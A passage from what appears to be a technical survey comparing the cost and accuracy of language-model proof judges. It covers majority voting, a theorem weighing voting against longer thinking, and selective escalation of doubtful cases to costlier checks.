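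Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 100 times as much as gpt-oss-120B and was about as accurate on this sample. Averaged over four runs, gpt-oss-120B was 0.5 points behind Opus, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.3 points behind to 3.4 points ahead. It may be slightly less accurate than Opus, but it is unlikely to be five or more points behind. Raising Gemini's reasoning effort cost about 11 cents more per proof and did not change its agreement.

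The majority vote didn't beat its best member. In the original run, gpt-oss-120B was more accurate than the vote for less than a fifth of the price, and on the four-run averages, DeepSeek was more accurate for less than half the price. Accepting a proof only if all three models pass it was also more accurate than the vote and costs no more. Applying the same rule to three runs of gpt-oss-120B was almost as accurate and cost 96 cents.

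The cheap models probably benefited most from the reference solutions that these judges could consult. Grayzel notes that Naik and colleagues, who gave their judges no reference, found cheap models about 10% less accurate than the frontier models. The prices may also change, because outside companies host the open models and set their own rates. A user who wants a graded score instead of a pass or fail may still have a reason to pay more. On the 200 proofs, the expensive models' quality rankings matched the human graders' slightly more closely, although the cheap models reached similar figures on the full collection of 1,000.

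### What happens with a very large budget

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare a majority vote over $N$ calls to a model, each with a thinking budget of $b$ tokens, with one call that has a budget of $Nb$. They proved a theorem about which method does better as the budget grows.

In their model, each question has its own failure rate $p$, the probability that a single call gets it wrong. Calls on the same question are independent once $p$ is fixed, and the average of $p$ across questions is below one half. As $N$ grows, the vote becomes almost certain to be right on every question with $p$ below one half and almost certain to be wrong on every question with $p$ above it. The vote's failure rate therefore approaches a limit $F$, which is the share of questions with $p$ above one half plus half the share with $p$ exactly one half.

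The single call also improves as it thinks for longer, but in the model its failure rate levels off at some value $\varepsilon_\infty$, made up of the errors that no amount of thinking removes. For large enough $N$,

- the vote wins if $F < \varepsilon_\infty$;
- the long call wins if $F > \varepsilon_\infty$.

If the two limits are equal, the winner depends on how quickly each method approaches its limit.

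Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a model whose failure rate is $0.08 + 0.22e^{-b}$, where one unit of $b$ is the budget of a short call. A short call fails 16.1% of the time, and a very long one fails 8% of the time. Suppose that with probability $\rho$ all the short calls share one outcome, right or wrong, and that otherwise they are independent. As short calls are added, the vote's failure rate approaches $0.161\rho$. This limit is 3.2% when $\rho = 0.2$, so voting is more accurate than longer thinking, but it rises to 12.9% when $\rho = 0.8$, which makes longer thinking more accurate. The two methods have the same limiting failure rate when $\rho$ is about 0.5.

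The correlation between calls gives an upper bound on $F$ but generally doesn't determine its exact value. If single calls fail 5.5% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.12, $F$ could be anything from zero to 3.1%. If longer thinking can't bring the failure rate below 3.1%, voting is therefore sure to be more accurate with enough calls.

The theorem concerns answers in general and wasn't tested on critics. To apply it to a critic, a researcher should treat flawed and correct solutions separately. Suppose there are 100 flawed solutions, and each run misses the error with probability 0.2 in 70 of them and 0.8 in the other 30. A single run misses 38 errors on average, and a very large majority vote misses 30. One long check is the better choice if enough thinking brings its average below 30 misses. However, the theorem doesn't cover the many critics that miss more than half of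 all errors.

It also doesn't cover the any-flag rule, which would eventually catch all 100 errors in the example, but with more and more false alarms.

No published study seems to have measured the limits of both longer thinking and voting for a critic. GPT-5.5 missed about 27% of invalid proofs at each of its two highest effort settings, which may be close to the lowest miss rate it can reach by thinking longer. Finding the limit for voting would require running the critic many times on the same proofs to see which errors it usually misses.

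The theorem also counts only thinking tokens, which favours the vote when the input is long. In Anchan and Sen's own bookkeeping experiment, on ledgers with 100 transactions, an agent that carried its whole history read about 2 million input tokens per ledger, while a chain of fresh agents that passed on short notes read about 200,000. Both systems wrote about 10,000 tokens.

### Spending more only on doubtful cases

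A user can put more effort into checking some solutions than others. A low-effort check can accept the clearly correct ones, reject the clearly wrong ones and pass the rest to a high-effort check. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out when each choice is best.

Suppose a quick check gives a probability $w$ that a solution is correct. Running a thorough check counts as 1 unit of loss, accepting a wrong solution as 10, and rejecting a correct one as 5. The expected loss is $10(1-w)$ for accepting the solution and $5w$ for rejecting it. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to accept when $w$ is above 0.9, reject when it is below 0.2, and run the thorough check in between. Kiyani and colleagues proved that, with accurate probabilities, some two-threshold rule is always optimal.

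The probabilities from the low-compute check have to be calibrated, so that 90% of the solutions with a score of 0.9 are correct. They also have to be decisive, because if every score is near 0.5, every solution goes to the high-compute check and no compute is saved. Khalifa and colleagues report a different problem with critics like ThinkPRM, which are overconfident, so their scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1. Such a critic would rarely send a solution to the second check, even when its own score was wrong.

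Kiyani and colleagues also send a small random sample of the clear cases to the resource-intensive check to guard against confident mistakes. Their software uses the results to adjust the thresholds, which keeps both kinds of error close to rates the user chooses in advance.

In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, a model proposed one digit at a time. With a compute-heavy check of every digit, the model solved 44.2% of the puzzles and needed 5.32 heavy checks per puzzle. Selective checking solved 43.1% with 2.87, and a lighter check alone solved 33.6%. Selective checking avoided fewer heavy checks on the hardest problems in the MATH collection, where the lighter check's scores were less decisive. Accuracy there fell from 63.5% to 60% as heavy checks per problem fell from 2.8 to 2.

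Disagreement among quick checks can also signal doubt. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a critic called FlexiVe that first makes several quick checks of the whole solution. FlexiVe accepts their verdict if enough of them agree, and otherwise uses one or more slow checks to decide. For the solution about multiples of 4 or 6, suppose five of eight quick checks find no error and three return "step 2". Only 62.5% agree, so with a threshold of 75%, FlexiVe would run at least one slow check.

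In an untrained model, a quick check used 27 to 40 times fewer tokens than a slow one. Eight quick checks use about a quarter as many tokens as one slow check, and if a quarter of solutions also need a slow check, the average per solution is about half the tokens of a slow check. Only 39% to 56% of the errors reported by untrained quick checks were real, so Zhong and colleagues trained FlexiVe specifically to make quick checks. With eight of them, FlexiVe scored higher than the baseline on the MATH part of ProcessBench and used about a third as many tokens. It can't recover from an error that all the quick checks miss, because the process ends when they agree.

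*Dyve* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system from the same team, varies how much it writes at each step. It approves an easy step with a single token, writes up to 8,192 tokens about a harder one, and stops at the first error. Dyve averaged 55.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 42.0 for the model it was trained from, and took less time per solution.

Most of that gain probably came from training rather than from how Dyve divides its effort. On the MATH part, training on carefully filtered labels raised the score from 34.7 to 56.0, and teaching the critic which steps needed a long analysis added only 2.3 points. The untrained score of 42.0 also looks low, since Kim and colleagues got 54.5 from a model half the size in a single pass.

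All these schemes depend on the costly check being better than the cheap one. Kiyani and colleagues treat the costly check's verdict as the truth, which isn't safe for proofs. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which the three cheap judges' combined verdict differed from the human grade. GPT-5.5's verdict matched the human grade on 22 proofs and the cheap judges' verdict on 18.

At Grayzel's prices, running gpt-oss-120B three times on each of 200 proofs would cost $0.96, compared with $32.45 for using Claude Opus 4.7 on all of them. Opus was no more accurate than gpt-oss-120B on those proofs overall. Sending 30 doubtful proofs to Opus after the gpt-oss-120B runs would bring the total to about $5.80, but the user could skip this second stage unless Opus does better on the doubtful proofs.
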